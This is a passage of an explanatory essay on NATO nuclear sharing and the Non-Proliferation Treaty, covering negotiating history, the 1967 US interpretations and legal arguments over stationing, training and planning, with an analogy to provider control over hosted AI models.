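# NATO Nuclear Sharing and Hosted AI Models: Control Without Transfer

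## What are nuclear sharing and hosted AI models?

Nuclear sharing is a NATO arrangement in which the United States keeps some of its nuclear weapons on the territory of allies that have none of their own. Several of those allies train their pilots to drop the weapons in a war. The first American theatre nuclear weapons reached Europe in September 1954, before the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The NPT prohibits the nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone. The United States and its allies hold that nuclear sharing complies with the treaty because the weapons stay in American custody unless there is a decision to go to war. Many other parties to the treaty disagree.

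A hosted AI model runs on servers its provider controls. Users, often in other countries, send it text or images over a network and get results back, while the model itself stays on those servers. Nuclear sharing and hosted AI have little in common as technology, but they raise a similar question. If a state may benefit from a weapon it does not control without receiving a transfer, is the same true of a model? The question became practical in June 2026, when a US order cut foreign nationals off from two hosted models.

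### What Articles I and II forbid

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party, including Germany and Italy, is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article I binds the nuclear-weapon states, and Article II binds the others. The wording below comes from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

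Article I contains three bans. Under one of them, a nuclear-weapon state undertakes "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The recipient could be a non-nuclear state, an alliance, a private body or another nuclear power.

Another ban is on handing over "control over such weapons or explosive devices directly, or indirectly". A state could break it without moving a weapon. If the United States gave the Belgian government the power to arm and use an American bomb stored in a vault in Belgium, it would have handed over control of the bomb.

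Under the last ban, a nuclear-weapon state may not "in any way" assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, or to acquire control over them. This would cover supplying blueprints as well as quiet encouragement. Unlike the bans on transfer, it does not cover help to a country that already counts as a nuclear-weapon state.

Article II sets out the corresponding obligations of non-nuclear-weapon states. Each agrees not to receive the transfer of nuclear weapons or of control over them, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to "seek or receive any assistance in the manufacture" of them. This assistance clause is narrower than the one in Article I, which also covers help in gaining control over a weapon.

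The treaty defines "nuclear-weapon State" but not "transfer" or "control". Articles I and II do not mention aircraft, pilot training, or keeping one's own weapons on another country's soil. The United States set out its own reading of these gaps before the treaty opened for signature, in answers to its allies dated April 1967 (the 1967 US interpretations).

### Nuclear sharing today

The number of American nuclear bombs in Europe is secret. In a February 2022 factsheet, NATO disclosed only that "a limited number" of B61 bombs were at "certain locations in Europe". The best public figures come from the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation whose nuclear team presents them as estimates based on government documents, press reports, satellite images and private conversations with officials.

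*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 100 US bombs are kept at six bases in five countries (Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey). All are B61-12s, guided bombs with a yield of up to 50 kilotons, about three times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running worldwide count, gives 100 to 120 and includes the United Kingdom as a possible sixth country. *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) breaks the total down by base. The second column of the table names the stationing state, the ally on whose soil the weapons are kept.

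| Base | Stationing state | Estimated bombs | Aircraft that would carry them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel | Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s (F-35As expected from 2027) |
| Volkel | Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35As |
| Büchel | Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados (F-35As expected from 2027) |
| Ghedi | Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornados (F-35As on order) |
| Aviano | Italy | 20–30 | American F-16s |
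| Incirlik | Turkey | 20–30 | American aircraft, which would have to fly in; Turkish F-16s only as a contingency |

The rows add up to between 80 and 120 bombs, so the figure for any single base is a rough estimate. Only about half of the bombs, 40 to 60, are there mainly for allied aircraft, which the phrase "nuclear sharing" obscures. The question of transfer is much less pressing for an American bomb that an American crew would drop from an American jet than for one meant for a Belgian pilot.

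Flight patterns in 2025 suggested that nuclear bombs had been delivered to Lakenheath, an American air base in eastern England, but construction there was unfinished, and Kristensen and colleagues leave open whether the aircraft carried any. They expect about 20 bombs at the base once it is ready. Separately, the British government plans to buy at least 12 F-35As and join the sharing mission from the mid-2030s. Although Britain has its own nuclear weapons, Article I's bans on transfer still apply to it as a recipient, because they cover "any recipient whatsoever".

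At allied bases, a US Air Force unit called a Munitions Support Squadron receives, guards, stores and maintains the bombs. The squadron usually has 125 to 150 people, according to *F-35A is not enough. Infrastructure as the bottleneck of nuclear sharing*, an article in the Polish defence outlet Defence24. The bombs are kept in vaults under the floors of the aircraft shelters, up to four to a vault, and stay inside the shelter until a crew loads them. The stationing state provides most of the surrounding support, including security forces, trained air crews and weapons personnel. Its units must pass recurring inspections, and a unit that fails one loses its nuclear role until it has fixed the problems. The United States therefore has custody of the bombs in peacetime, in the sense that it physically guards and possesses them. Each bomb also contains a coded lock, the permissive action link,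 which must be released before the bomb can be used.

The aircraft are "dual-capable", meaning they can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. The allies own them and normally fly them on conventional missions. The Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian air forces have an active nuclear strike role. Turkey and Greece have a reserve role, and Greece stores no bombs. NATO's 2022 factsheet counted seven allies that contribute such aircraft, which matches this list if the United States is the seventh.

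The allies practise every autumn in an exercise called Steadfast Noon. The 2026 exercise has a start date of 13 October in Italy, with 17 nations and no live weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO launches nuclear deterrence drill as tensions rise globally* (2026). Most of the participants have no nuclear role and support the strike aircraft with conventional ones, as Scandinavian fighters did in 2025.

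The Nuclear Planning Group, which dates from 1966 and includes every ally except France, handles the political side. Its members consult on nuclear policy, plans, exercises and the placing of forces, in peace and in war. Little of this reaches the public. After the group's defence ministers met on 18 June 2026, NATO (2026) issued a one-paragraph statement in which they agreed to modernise the alliance's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning. The statement mentions no specific bases or numbers, but it was still the group's first since 2007, as Flatoff (2026) points out in *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe*.

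According to NATO's 2022 account, a nuclear mission needs "explicit political approval" from the Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. For American bombs, the essential authorisation is the president's. NATO says the allies share the deterrence mission and the political responsibility for it, and that this "is not the sharing of nuclear weapons".

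That summary depends on an ambiguity in the word "control". In its current account of nuclear policy, NATO (2026) writes that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of its weapons in Europe. On the same page, it writes that the allies retain "political control of all aspects" of the alliance's nuclear decision-making. Both statements can be true only if "control" means power over the bomb in the first and a say in the policy in the second. The NPT forbids transferring control, directly or indirectly, but does not define it. Much of the dispute over nuclear sharing is about how much say an ally can have before it amounts to power over the bomb.

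The arrangement may soon grow. Poland and Lithuania confirmed in June 2026 that they were in talks with Washington about a role. Poland has since applied to join the dual-capable aircraft programme, according to UNN's *Polish pilots will be trained to operate F-35s equipped with nuclear bombs*, which relays a report in the newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza based on unnamed alliance sources. Polish pilots would reportedly train for the mission while the bombs stayed in other countries, partly because some European allies worry about the NPT. If so, Poland's role would be closer to the AI case in one respect, since the thing shared would remain abroad.

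NATO is also no longer the only alliance with a similar arrangement. Russia has supplied Belarus with nuclear-capable launchers and is close to finishing what looks like a warhead storage site there. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia would keep control of the warheads, but they do not know whether any have arrived.

### Weights, servers and access

A modern AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Its developers start from random values and adjust them, over weeks or months of computing, until the model predicts its training data well. The final numbers are the model weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

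Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but copying it takes almost none. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without permission. They can also retrain it, for instance so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the developer has no technical way to take the copy back. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and so permanently give up this kind of control over it.

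To run a language model, a server loads the model's weights into the memory of specialised chips and converts the user's text into numbers. It uses these numbers and the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The weights do not change while it does this and never appear in the answer, so millions of people can use the model without receiving a copy of it.

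Users reach a hosted model through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), an agreed format in which one program sends requests to another. The user's software sends the text, the name of the model it wants and a key, a string of characters that identifies the account. The provider's server checks the key, runs the model and sends back the output. A ministry could build such calls into its own software so that its staff never see the provider's name, but every request would still go to the provider's server.

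The user receives the model's output, such as a translation, a piece of code, or an analysis of a document, and can keep it after access ends. The user does not receive the weights, and without them cannot run the model on its own machines or examine how it works. However, a user that collects a great many outputs can partly reproduce the model's abilities by training another model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation. The imitation can be quite good. This has no equivalent at Kleine Brogel, where practising with dummy bombs does not teach pilots how to build real ones.

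The provider is involved in every use of the model. It can log requests and read them later. It can refuse them by training the model to decline or by using a separate filter to block the question or the answer. It can change the model without changing its name, so that the same question gets a different answer next week and the user may not know why. It can also cut off access for one account, one country or everybody by cancelling keys. It can do all of this without the user's consent and without visiting the user's territory.

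The provider of a hosted model is usually a company. The provider state is the state whose law governs that company, and the user state is a foreign state whose government, firms or residents use the model. The United States owns the nuclear weapons and gives the orders itself, whereas a provider state's power over a hosted model depends on what it can legally compel the company holding the weights to do.

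The word "host" refers to opposite roles in the two fields. In nuclear sharing, the host is a state such as Belgium or Turkey, which provides the territory where the bombs are kept but does not control them. In computing, the host runs the software and controls it. The nuclear host therefore corresponds to the user state of a hosted AI model, and the United States corresponds to the provider state. Calling the nuclear host the "stationing state" avoids this confusion.

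Both senses of "hosting" can apply to the same data centre. An American company may run its model near Frankfurt, for speed or to satisfy European customers. Germany then hosts the model as it hosts the bombs at Büchel, by providing the ground. The company hosts it in the computing sense, and from the United States it can still log or refuse requests, alter the model and cut off access. The server's location is a poor guide to who controls the model, though it does mean that the German authorities could seize the machines.

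## How did the treaty's wording come to leave room for nuclear sharing?

NATO settled the basic arrangement for American warheads in Europe in December 1957, more than seven years before the United States presented a draft treaty to the negotiators in Geneva. The practice therefore already existed when diplomats wrote Articles I and II, and the United States wanted a text that left it alone. The Soviet Union cared most about keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The diplomats found wording that served both purposes, partly by not mentioning stationing, training or joint planning.

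### The stockpile and the Multilateral Force

In October 1957 the Soviet Union, which was aiming large numbers of missiles at Western Europe, launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Europeans began to doubt that the United States would defend them if a Soviet strike could reach American cities. At a summit in Paris that December, the NATO governments agreed to set up stocks of nuclear warheads for the alliance's defence. According to *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017), the United States kept custody of the warheads and stored them with the host country's consent. Nobody could fit one to an aircraft, gun or missile for use until the US president released it to NATO's supreme commander, who is always an American, and the weapon then came under NATO's control.

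This gave the allies a part in using the weapons but little say in planning for their use, and some wanted more. France tested its own bomb in 1960, and officials in both Washington and Moscow worried that West Germany would want one next. In response, the United States proposed the Multilateral Force in December 1960, a fleet armed with nuclear missiles that NATO members would run together with mixed-nationality crews. The first plan used five submarines, but President Kennedy switched to surface ships in 1963. The American president would have kept sole power to release the missiles, through coded locks.

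The plan had several purposes, most of them centered on West Germany. A share in the fleet would give Bonn a greater voice in nuclear decisions and tie it to an American-led alliance, leaving it less reason to build a bomb. Kennedy's government took the danger of further spread seriously. In February 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that eight more countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years.

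Moscow thought the fleet would bring about what it was supposed to prevent. In April 1963 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told the Americans that West Germany would begin by trying to replace unanimous decisions with majority ones, which would end the American veto. He cared less about who held the veto at the time than about whether it would last. He did not object to NATO's existing arrangements. In October 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his Warsaw Pact allies that he would not oppose those arrangements either, provided that a non-proliferation agreement constrained West Germany. Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader, protested and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral nuclear forces by name.

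Few NATO members besides West Germany supported the Multilateral Force. France opposed it, and Britain proposed an alternative, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, which would have pooled British and American submarines and British bombers with a smaller jointly crewed element. In December 1964 President Johnson ordered his officials to stop pressing the allies about the force, and leaked the classified order to a newspaper so that Moscow would hear of it. McNamara then suggested a committee in which allies would consult on nuclear planning, which grew into the Nuclear Planning Group. In the jargon of the time, consultation, planning and training were "software" and a shared fleet was "hardware". The eventual bargain with Moscow followed this division quite closely.

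### Three positions in Geneva

The treaty was negotiated mainly in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. The committee had five NATO members (though France never took its seat), five Warsaw Pact members, and eight non-aligned states, including India, Mexico and Sweden. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2025), a legal study based partly on the committee's records, finds three broad positions in the committee.

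The Western position was the most permissive. Under the American draft of August 1965, nuclear states would not transfer weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state or do anything to increase the number of states or organisations with "independent power" to use them. Both phrases left room for the Multilateral Force, because no single country would control the fleet and the United States would keep its veto. On 1 March 1966 the British delegate made the idea a general test, saying that proliferation happened when a non-nuclear state or group of states acquired an "independent capability to fire nuclear weapons" without the "explicit and concurrent decision" of a nuclear state. Johnson had given the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, much the same definition in a letter that January.

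Under the British test, a non-nuclear state can store the weapons, train with them, help plan their use and even own a share in the missiles without this counting as proliferation, as long as a nuclear state has to agree before anyone fires. The test is easy to apply because it depends only on this veto. But it ignores whatever the non-nuclear state gains short of the power to fire, and it doesn't address Dobrynin's worry that the members of a joint force might later change its voting rules.

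The Soviet Union replied with its own draft in September 1965. It would have barred nuclear states from giving others the right "to participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons, and from handing weapons, or control over their placement and use, to the soldiers of non-nuclear states, even those under an alliance's command. These bans would have covered much more than the Multilateral Force, since an Italian pilot who dropped an American bomb would clearly be participating in its use. Spurgeon Keeny, who worked on the subject at the US National Security Council, warned in October 1965 that he would read the draft as a ban on NATO's existing arrangements. He also guessed that Moscow might give up the language if Washington abandoned the Multilateral Force.

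In July 1966 the Mexican delegate observed that neither superpower's draft seemed to forbid a nuclear state to station weapons abroad, so long as it kept them under its "control". The Soviet Union had its own reasons to want that freedom. *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, Selezneva's chapter from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, points out that Moscow kept a sizeable nuclear force on its allies' territory but gave them no access to the weapons and no part in planning. A ban on stationing would therefore have restricted both alliances, whereas Moscow would have given up almost nothing under a ban on allied participation.

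Most of the non-aligned states wanted to go further than either superpower. India saw no reason to give members of military alliances a "special dispensation", which would divide the world into nuclear states, their protected allies and everyone else. Poland, though a Soviet ally, argued for banning the movement of weapons to another country even if their ownership and control did not change. In February 1967 Mexico proposed language on behalf of the Latin American states that would have banned the receipt, storage, installation and deployment of nuclear weapons on a party's territory, including by anyone else on its behalf. Washington and Moscow had agreed their own text of Articles I and II by then, but they did not present it to the committee until August, and they left out Mexico's wording, which would have ended stationing.

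All sides could appeal to the same UN resolution. In November 1965 the General Assembly voted 93 to 0, with five abstentions, for a treaty "void of any loop-holes" through which nuclear weapons might spread, directly or indirectly. The United States voted in favour because it considered NATO's arrangements consistent with the text. Two months later, Kosygin quoted the "loop-holes" phrase when he asked Johnson what NATO was planning.

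### The bargain of autumn 1966

By April 1966 the committee was stuck, and the two superpowers set out to settle the problem between themselves. In June Dobrynin told William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that Moscow was not concerned about NATO's present arrangements or about closer consultation. The Soviets now mainly asked whether an ally could take possession of an American weapon and use it over American objections. In September the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, removed the other obstacle by telling Johnson that nobody expected a "hardware solution" any longer, provided that Germans knew what say they would have in nuclear strategy.

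Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met in New York on 22 September and agreed to draft Articles I and II together. The plan nearly failed the next day, when the Soviet delegation accused the United States at the General Assembly of leaving loopholes for West Germany. Rusk complained sharply when he saw Gromyko again on 24 September. Gromyko then made the concession on which the rest depended, saying that the treaty should set out what was forbidden, not what was allowed, and should deal with warheads, not the means of delivering them. According to Alberque, the two men also agreed that the treaty would not govern nuclear weapons in a general war.

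Three diplomats from each side spent the following week on the wording. The Soviet negotiators gave up their ban on "participation" in nuclear arrangements. They also dropped language on "access" to the weapons, on their "emplacement" on allied soil and on information about their use (language that would have prevented training). The Americans gave up the Multilateral Force and accepted a ban on transfers through a group of states. George Bunn, one of the American negotiators, later wrote that his side had thereby protected both NATO consultations and "two-key" arrangements, in which an ally and the United States must each act before a weapon can be fired.

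The negotiators still had to ban transfers to an alliance without naming one. According to Selezneva, Johnson and his advisers would not accept a version that listed non-nuclear states, alliances and groups of states. Gromyko kept asking for an explicit reference to alliances, and Foster answered that the United States would not sign a treaty whose text prohibited nuclear sharing. Gromyko finally proposed "to any recipient whatsoever". An alliance is a recipient, so the phrase ruled out a NATO fleet that owned its warheads, without singling out NATO or, in particular, West Germany.

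"Transfer" and "control" were useful for a similar reason, because neither side had to accept the other's account of where control began. Once the negotiators had dropped the ban on participation, the Americans could say that an ally with a voice in planning had received no control, because the president could still refuse to release the bombs. The Soviets could say that the treaty denied control to West Germany, and Rusk had assured Gromyko that no West German would ever be able to fire a nuclear weapon without American consent.

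Historians disagree about whether the vagueness was deliberate. Alberque writes that the Americans went over every word with the Soviets to remove ambiguities. Hood, drawing on the work of Daniel Khalessi, argues that the Americans sought ambiguous wording because Moscow would not accept any that openly allowed NATO's arrangements. Hood's account fits the result better, because the treaty does not define its two most important words and the Americans were writing explanations of them within months. The negotiators may still have understood each other better in conversation than they were willing to put on paper.

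The Americans also thought they had conceded less than it may have seemed in Moscow. On 15 October Rusk sent Johnson the draft of Article I with five assurances. The text would not disturb existing arrangements, interfere with a NATO decision to go to war or with a planning committee, or stop the United States from assigning more weapons to the alliance. Nor would it prevent a federated European state from inheriting the nuclear status of one of its members. Finally, a multilateral body with non-nuclear members would still be possible, provided that it did not own the warheads. Johnson reportedly thought there was "not one chance in a hundred" that the Soviets would accept the deal, but he approved the text. The two governments finished it in December 1966, the same month NATO announced the Nuclear Planning Group.

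### The 1967 US interpretations, question by question

West Germany wanted to know exactly what the Soviets had understood. In January 1967 Foster answered twelve questions from its diplomats. Alberque dates this to 18 January, in Bonn, but an American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1967) between Foster and the West German ambassador about the draft articles is dated 13 January, so there may have been more than one meeting. Foster conceded that the Soviets would not be "enthusiastic about some of our interpretations", but said they had agreed that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. The Americans then cut the list to four questions, discussed the answers with their allies in April, and gave them to the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, on 28 April.

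On the question of what may be transferred, the United States answered that the treaty covered only what was prohibited. Nobody could receive nuclear bombs or warheads, or control over them. The ban also covered nuclear explosives intended for peaceful purposes, because these could easily become weapons. It did not cover delivery vehicles transferred without warheads. On this reading, the allies' dual-capable aircraft do not violate the treaty.

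**May allies consult and plan together?** The answer was that the treaty did not deal with this, as long as no transfer of weapons or control resulted. The condition is reasonable, but it leaves open whether joint planning itself gives an ally some control. An objector who thinks it does can accept the answer and still conclude that the Nuclear Planning Group breaks the treaty.

One question was whether the treaty allowed the United States to deploy weapons "owned and controlled by the United States" on allied territory. That wording assumes much of what critics dispute. The Americans replied that such deployments involved no transfer of weapons or control "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", at which point the treaty would "no longer be controlling", meaning it would no longer bind.

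This last answer contains two claims. The first is that storing an American bomb in a guarded vault abroad transfers nothing. The second is that the treaty stops applying once there is a decision to go to war, which the Americans needed because the plan was for allied pilots to take off with the bombs. The answer does not specify whose decision counts or how large the war must be. Whether a treaty can lapse in this way is a separate legal dispute. *Nuclear Weapons, NATO, and the EU* (Nassauer, 2000), a critic's talk to a disarmament conference, reports a warning from Leonard Meeker, then the State Department's legal adviser. He said that if the wartime exception remained implicit, the delegation should make it perfectly clear in Geneva, or others might later accuse the United States of negotiating "under false pretenses".

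Some European governments wondered whether the treaty would stand in the way of European unification if Britain or France took its nuclear weapons into a united Europe. The United States answered that a new federated state could inherit the nuclear status of a state that had joined it, but only if the new state controlled its own defence and security-related foreign policy. A looser multilateral body could not receive nuclear weapons or control over them. West Germany could therefore one day be part of a nuclear-armed European state, but it could not acquire a share of the weapons through such a body.

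### Who saw the answers, and when

NATO's members saw the four answers in April 1967 and received the final version on 3 May, a few days after Roshchin did. There is little evidence about who was told outside the two alliances. Mohamed Shaker, who wrote a three-volume history of the treaty in 1980, stated that the Americans had shared their interpretation with "key delegations" in Geneva, and NATO repeated this in 2009. As far as Hood and Nassauer report, neither account names the delegations. Hood and a research assistant searched the committee's negotiating records and found no mention of the American belief that the two articles allowed nuclear sharing.

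The Americans deliberately kept the answers out of public view. In April 1968 Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach wrote that a public discussion before the treaty went to the Senate would not be in the interest of the United States or its allies. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July, and 56 states had signed it by the time the answers came out in the Senate proceedings. Hood and Alberque date their release to 9 July, while Nassauer dates it to 10 July "at the earliest". Nassauer complains that most of the first signatories had no chance to read the answers before signing. He adds that the United States could have formally attached its interpretation to its signature, where every other party would have seen it.

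Alberque replies, in effect, that NATO's arrangements were no secret, since American officials had discussed them at the United Nations and newspapers and scholars had written about them for years. That is a fair point about stationing, and delegates could also see the gap in the text. In September 1967 India complained that the joint draft did not attempt to deal with nuclear weapons on other countries' territory or with the training of their forces. The reply is weaker on the wartime exception, which nobody could have found by reading Articles I and II.

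Sweden is the hardest case to square with the claim that other governments knew. It sat on the Geneva committee throughout the negotiations. According to research that Hood cites, a Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed in 1968 without knowing the American position, and that wartime use of the weapons by non-nuclear states went against its reasons for signing. This is one official's statement, made three decades later, and someone in Stockholm may have known more. But if Sweden was not among the "key delegations", that group cannot have been very large.

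Hood also cites Czechoslovakia, which declared in August 1967 that the joint text left "no loop-holes". She infers that it did not know of the American interpretation. This seems much weaker evidence, since a Soviet ally had every reason to praise a Soviet-backed text in public even if it knew of that interpretation.

### Did Moscow agree?

Alberque, who wrote his study in a personal capacity while he was a NATO arms control official, argues that the two superpowers deliberately wrote the articles to be compatible with nuclear sharing. His evidence includes Dobrynin's assurances, Gromyko's concession on delivery vehicles and the language the Soviets withdrew. He adds that the Soviets received the four answers without comment and did not raise NATO's arrangements again in the Geneva negotiations. This is strong evidence that the Soviets knew what they were leaving out. But much of it comes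 from American notes of the conversations, and even in these Gromyko reserved the right to return to the subject of consultation.

Katzenbach's letter of 10 April 1968 to Defense Secretary Clark Clifford is harder to reconcile with this account. In the letter, as Hood quotes it, Katzenbach describes NATO's deployments as "not explicitly sanctioned" by the two articles, because Moscow had been unwilling to endorse them. The Americans had warned the Soviets that official opposition to the interpretations would cause a "very serious problem". Katzenbach had heard nothing to suggest that Moscow would contradict them in public, but he cautioned that this did not mean it would "necessarily agree with them". He also accepted that the Soviets could not be expected to be bound by "unilateral interpretations". He was explaining to the Pentagon that its arrangements were safe, so he would presumably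 have mentioned a Soviet agreement if there had been one. Alberque cites this letter for the handover of the four answers but does not discuss Katzenbach's reservations.

This caveat does not seem to have been added at the last minute, either. *Questions Most Likely to be Asked* (1967), an American briefing paper apparently from March of that year, contains the same judgement that the Soviets understood the interpretations but could not be expected to approve NATO's arrangements publicly. US officials were aiming for "Soviet silence, or non-contradiction". Rusk feared that an open dispute would give opponents of the treaty in Germany and Italy a pretext. Because the Americans were seeking silence, the silence that followed is not good evidence of anything more.

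Selezneva's account from the Russian side is close to Katzenbach's. She writes that the Soviet Union "de facto accepted" a weaker form of nuclear sharing for the sake of the treaty, and she quotes a historian who called the outcome "an agreement to disagree". But she directly contradicts Alberque on one point, writing that Moscow did respond to the American answers and firmly stated that it would not be bound by one-sided interpretations. In her account, the Americans assured Moscow that it would not be bound by them, and took sole responsibility for what they had told their allies. Her source is a 1999 book by Roland Timerbaev, one of the three Soviet diplomats in the 1966 working group.

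The discrepancy matters because silence is easier to interpret as consent than a stated reservation is. Timerbaev was close to the events, but he published when Moscow had become much more critical of nuclear sharing. Katzenbach's remark about "unilateral interpretations" gives Timerbaev's version some support because it seems to echo a Soviet reservation, though it could also be Katzenbach's own legal judgement.

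Nassauer offers a different explanation for the lack of Soviet protest. Citing a declassified American document that he does not identify, he writes that the Soviets did not object because they knew too little about how nuclear sharing worked. They may well have lacked the operational details, but their 1965 draft had specifically covered the transfer of weapons to allied soldiers under an alliance's command, so they plainly knew that such soldiers had a role.

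Moscow most likely knew what the Americans meant, disliked it, and let it pass because the treaty gave it what it wanted most, a West Germany without its own bomb or a share in a nuclear fleet. It did not directly accuse NATO of violating the treaty until 2014, more than four decades later.

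## Do stationing, training and joint planning count as a transfer?

Washington and Moscow reached an understanding of the NPT in 1966 and 1967, but the treaty has more than 190 parties, and most of them had no part in those talks. For them, the meaning of "transfer" and "control" depends on the general rules for interpreting treaties. These rules support the American reading fairly clearly on stationing and more narrowly on joint planning. Whether training is lawful depends largely on what would happen in a war.

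### The rules of interpretation

The rules for interpreting treaties come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which a UN conference adopted in 1969. The United States never joined it but, like other states, accepts that these rules bind all states as custom. According to Hood, they were already custom when the NPT took effect in 1970.

Under Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith and gives its words their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's "object and purpose". The context includes the preamble and any agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must also consider what the parties have agreed or consistently done since, which for the NPT mostly means the record of its review conferences. A word can have a "special meaning" if the parties intended one.

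Article 32 lets an interpreter use the drafting record to confirm a reading, or to settle one if the ordinary method leaves the meaning ambiguous or produces an absurd result. Lawyers are stricter than historians about what belongs in this record. As Hood explains, a document counts only if it sheds light on an understanding the negotiating states shared. What one government wrote for itself or told its allies does not qualify unless the others saw it and agreed, which rules out many of the most revealing American papers.

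Hood and Colangelo disagree about how strictly to follow this order. Hood starts with the text and turns to the drafting record only where the text is unclear. Colangelo (2025), in *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law*, gives the record as much weight as the text. He quotes the UN's International Law Commission, which drafted the convention, as writing that all the elements go into a "crucible" together, and he takes a similar view of the whole process. In that passage, though, the commission was describing the elements of Article 31, and the drafting record comes under Article 32.

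### Stationing

Hood and Colangelo both look up "transfer" in the Merriam-Webster dictionary and find definitions that lead to different conclusions. One is to convey something "from one person, place, or situation to another", which the United States does when it flies a bomb to Belgium. Another is "to make over the possession or control of" something, which does not happen as long as an American unit keeps the bomb.

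The best textual argument against stationing is that Article I bans the transfer of weapons "or control over" them. If "transfer" already meant handing over control, the second ban would seem to add nothing, so the first should cover moving weapons even without handing over control. Hood is not convinced, because the drafters may have wanted one ban for weapons that change hands and another for control that passes while the weapon stays where it is.

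The treaty's wording also suggests that a transfer needs a recipient. Article I forbids transfer "to any recipient whatsoever", and Article II forbids a state to "receive the transfer". A company that ships a machine from its own factory in Texas to its own factory in Belgium has moved it, but nobody else has received it. At Kleine Brogel, an American squadron takes delivery of the bombs and keeps them. The Belgians cannot open the vault and take a bomb out, so it seems hard to argue that Belgium receives the bombs "indirectly" by providing the base and much of the security around it.

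Opponents argue that a treaty meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons should not be read as allowing them to spread to five more countries. Supporters answer that the number of countries that can decide to use the weapons has not grown, and that allies with American protection have less reason to build their own. Alberque (2025), in *China's Underwhelming Effort to Undermine NATO's Nuclear Deterrent*, lists West Germany, Italy, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea as places that gave up nuclear programmes because of sharing or stronger American guarantees. Only West Germany and Italy were in NATO, and their inclusion contradicts his claim, just before the list, that France was the only ally to pursue the bomb. Even if the history is right, it shows only that stationing can serve the treaty's purpose, not that the text allows it.

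The drafting record is more helpful, because the final text left out Mexico's proposed ban on stationing. Critics with no wish to help NATO naturally concluded that the treaty did not prohibit it. India complained about the gap in 1967, and in September 1968 Mauritius listed among the treaty's weaknesses that it "did not prohibit the storing or transporting of nuclear weapons" on the parties' territory.

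Hood still considers the question undecidable, partly because Czechoslovakia declared in 1967 that the text left no loopholes. But Alberque's 2025 paper cites a very similar Soviet statement from the same month as evidence that Moscow did not regard NATO's arrangements as proliferation. Since this wording has been used to support both conclusions, it probably supports neither. The remaining evidence on stationing favours the American reading.

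### Training

As far as the public record shows, allied pilots train with dummy bombs, so the training transfers no nuclear weapons. Hood notes that the answer could differ if allied personnel handled real weapons, and would then depend on whether they possessed the weapons and how much control they had over them.

The stronger objection relies on Article I's ban on assisting a non-nuclear state to acquire control over nuclear weapons. The United States trains Belgian pilots to drop American bombs in a war, which looks like help in acquiring control, even if control comes later or never. Hood does not consider this argument because she examines only whether these practices involve a transfer. In 2015, Russia directed its accusation at training and planning and did not mention the storage of the bombs. Hayashi (2021) quotes the accusation at length in *NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements Revisited*.

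Alberque replies that teaching a pilot to mount a bomb, fly to a target, release it and return "can in no way be seen" as proliferation. By proliferation he means acquiring weapons, gaining the power to fire them or learning how to build them. But Article I is broader, because it also bans help towards these things. He adds that Russia has trained Belarusian pilots and missile crews in the same way, which is awkward for Russia but does not make training lawful.

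A better defence is that an allied pilot can use the training only after the American president has released the weapon. The United States says the treaty no longer binds at that point, so the training prepares him for something the treaty does not forbid. The legality of the training depends on whether the treaty still applies in wartime and whether control passes to the ally when its aircraft takes off. If both are true, the United States is helping its allies prepare in peacetime for a breach.

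Even then, the case against the United States would be stronger than the case against its allies, because Article II's assistance clause is narrower than Article I's and does not cover help in gaining control over a weapon. Russia's claim that training violates both articles is therefore harder to support for Belgium than for the United States.

The drafting record again supports NATO's position, since the Soviets gave up the language that would have prevented training. India's 1967 complaint also covered this gap, and India repeated it in May 1968. If India had thought the ban on assistance covered training, it would have had no reason to complain about the gap.

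### Joint planning

The dispute over planning concerns the word "control". Merriam-Webster defines the verb as "to exercise restraining or directing influence over" or "to have power over". Under the first definition, an ally that successfully argues against a new deployment in the Nuclear Planning Group has exercised a restraining influence. Hood asks whether the second definition requires complete power over a weapon or only a share of that power.

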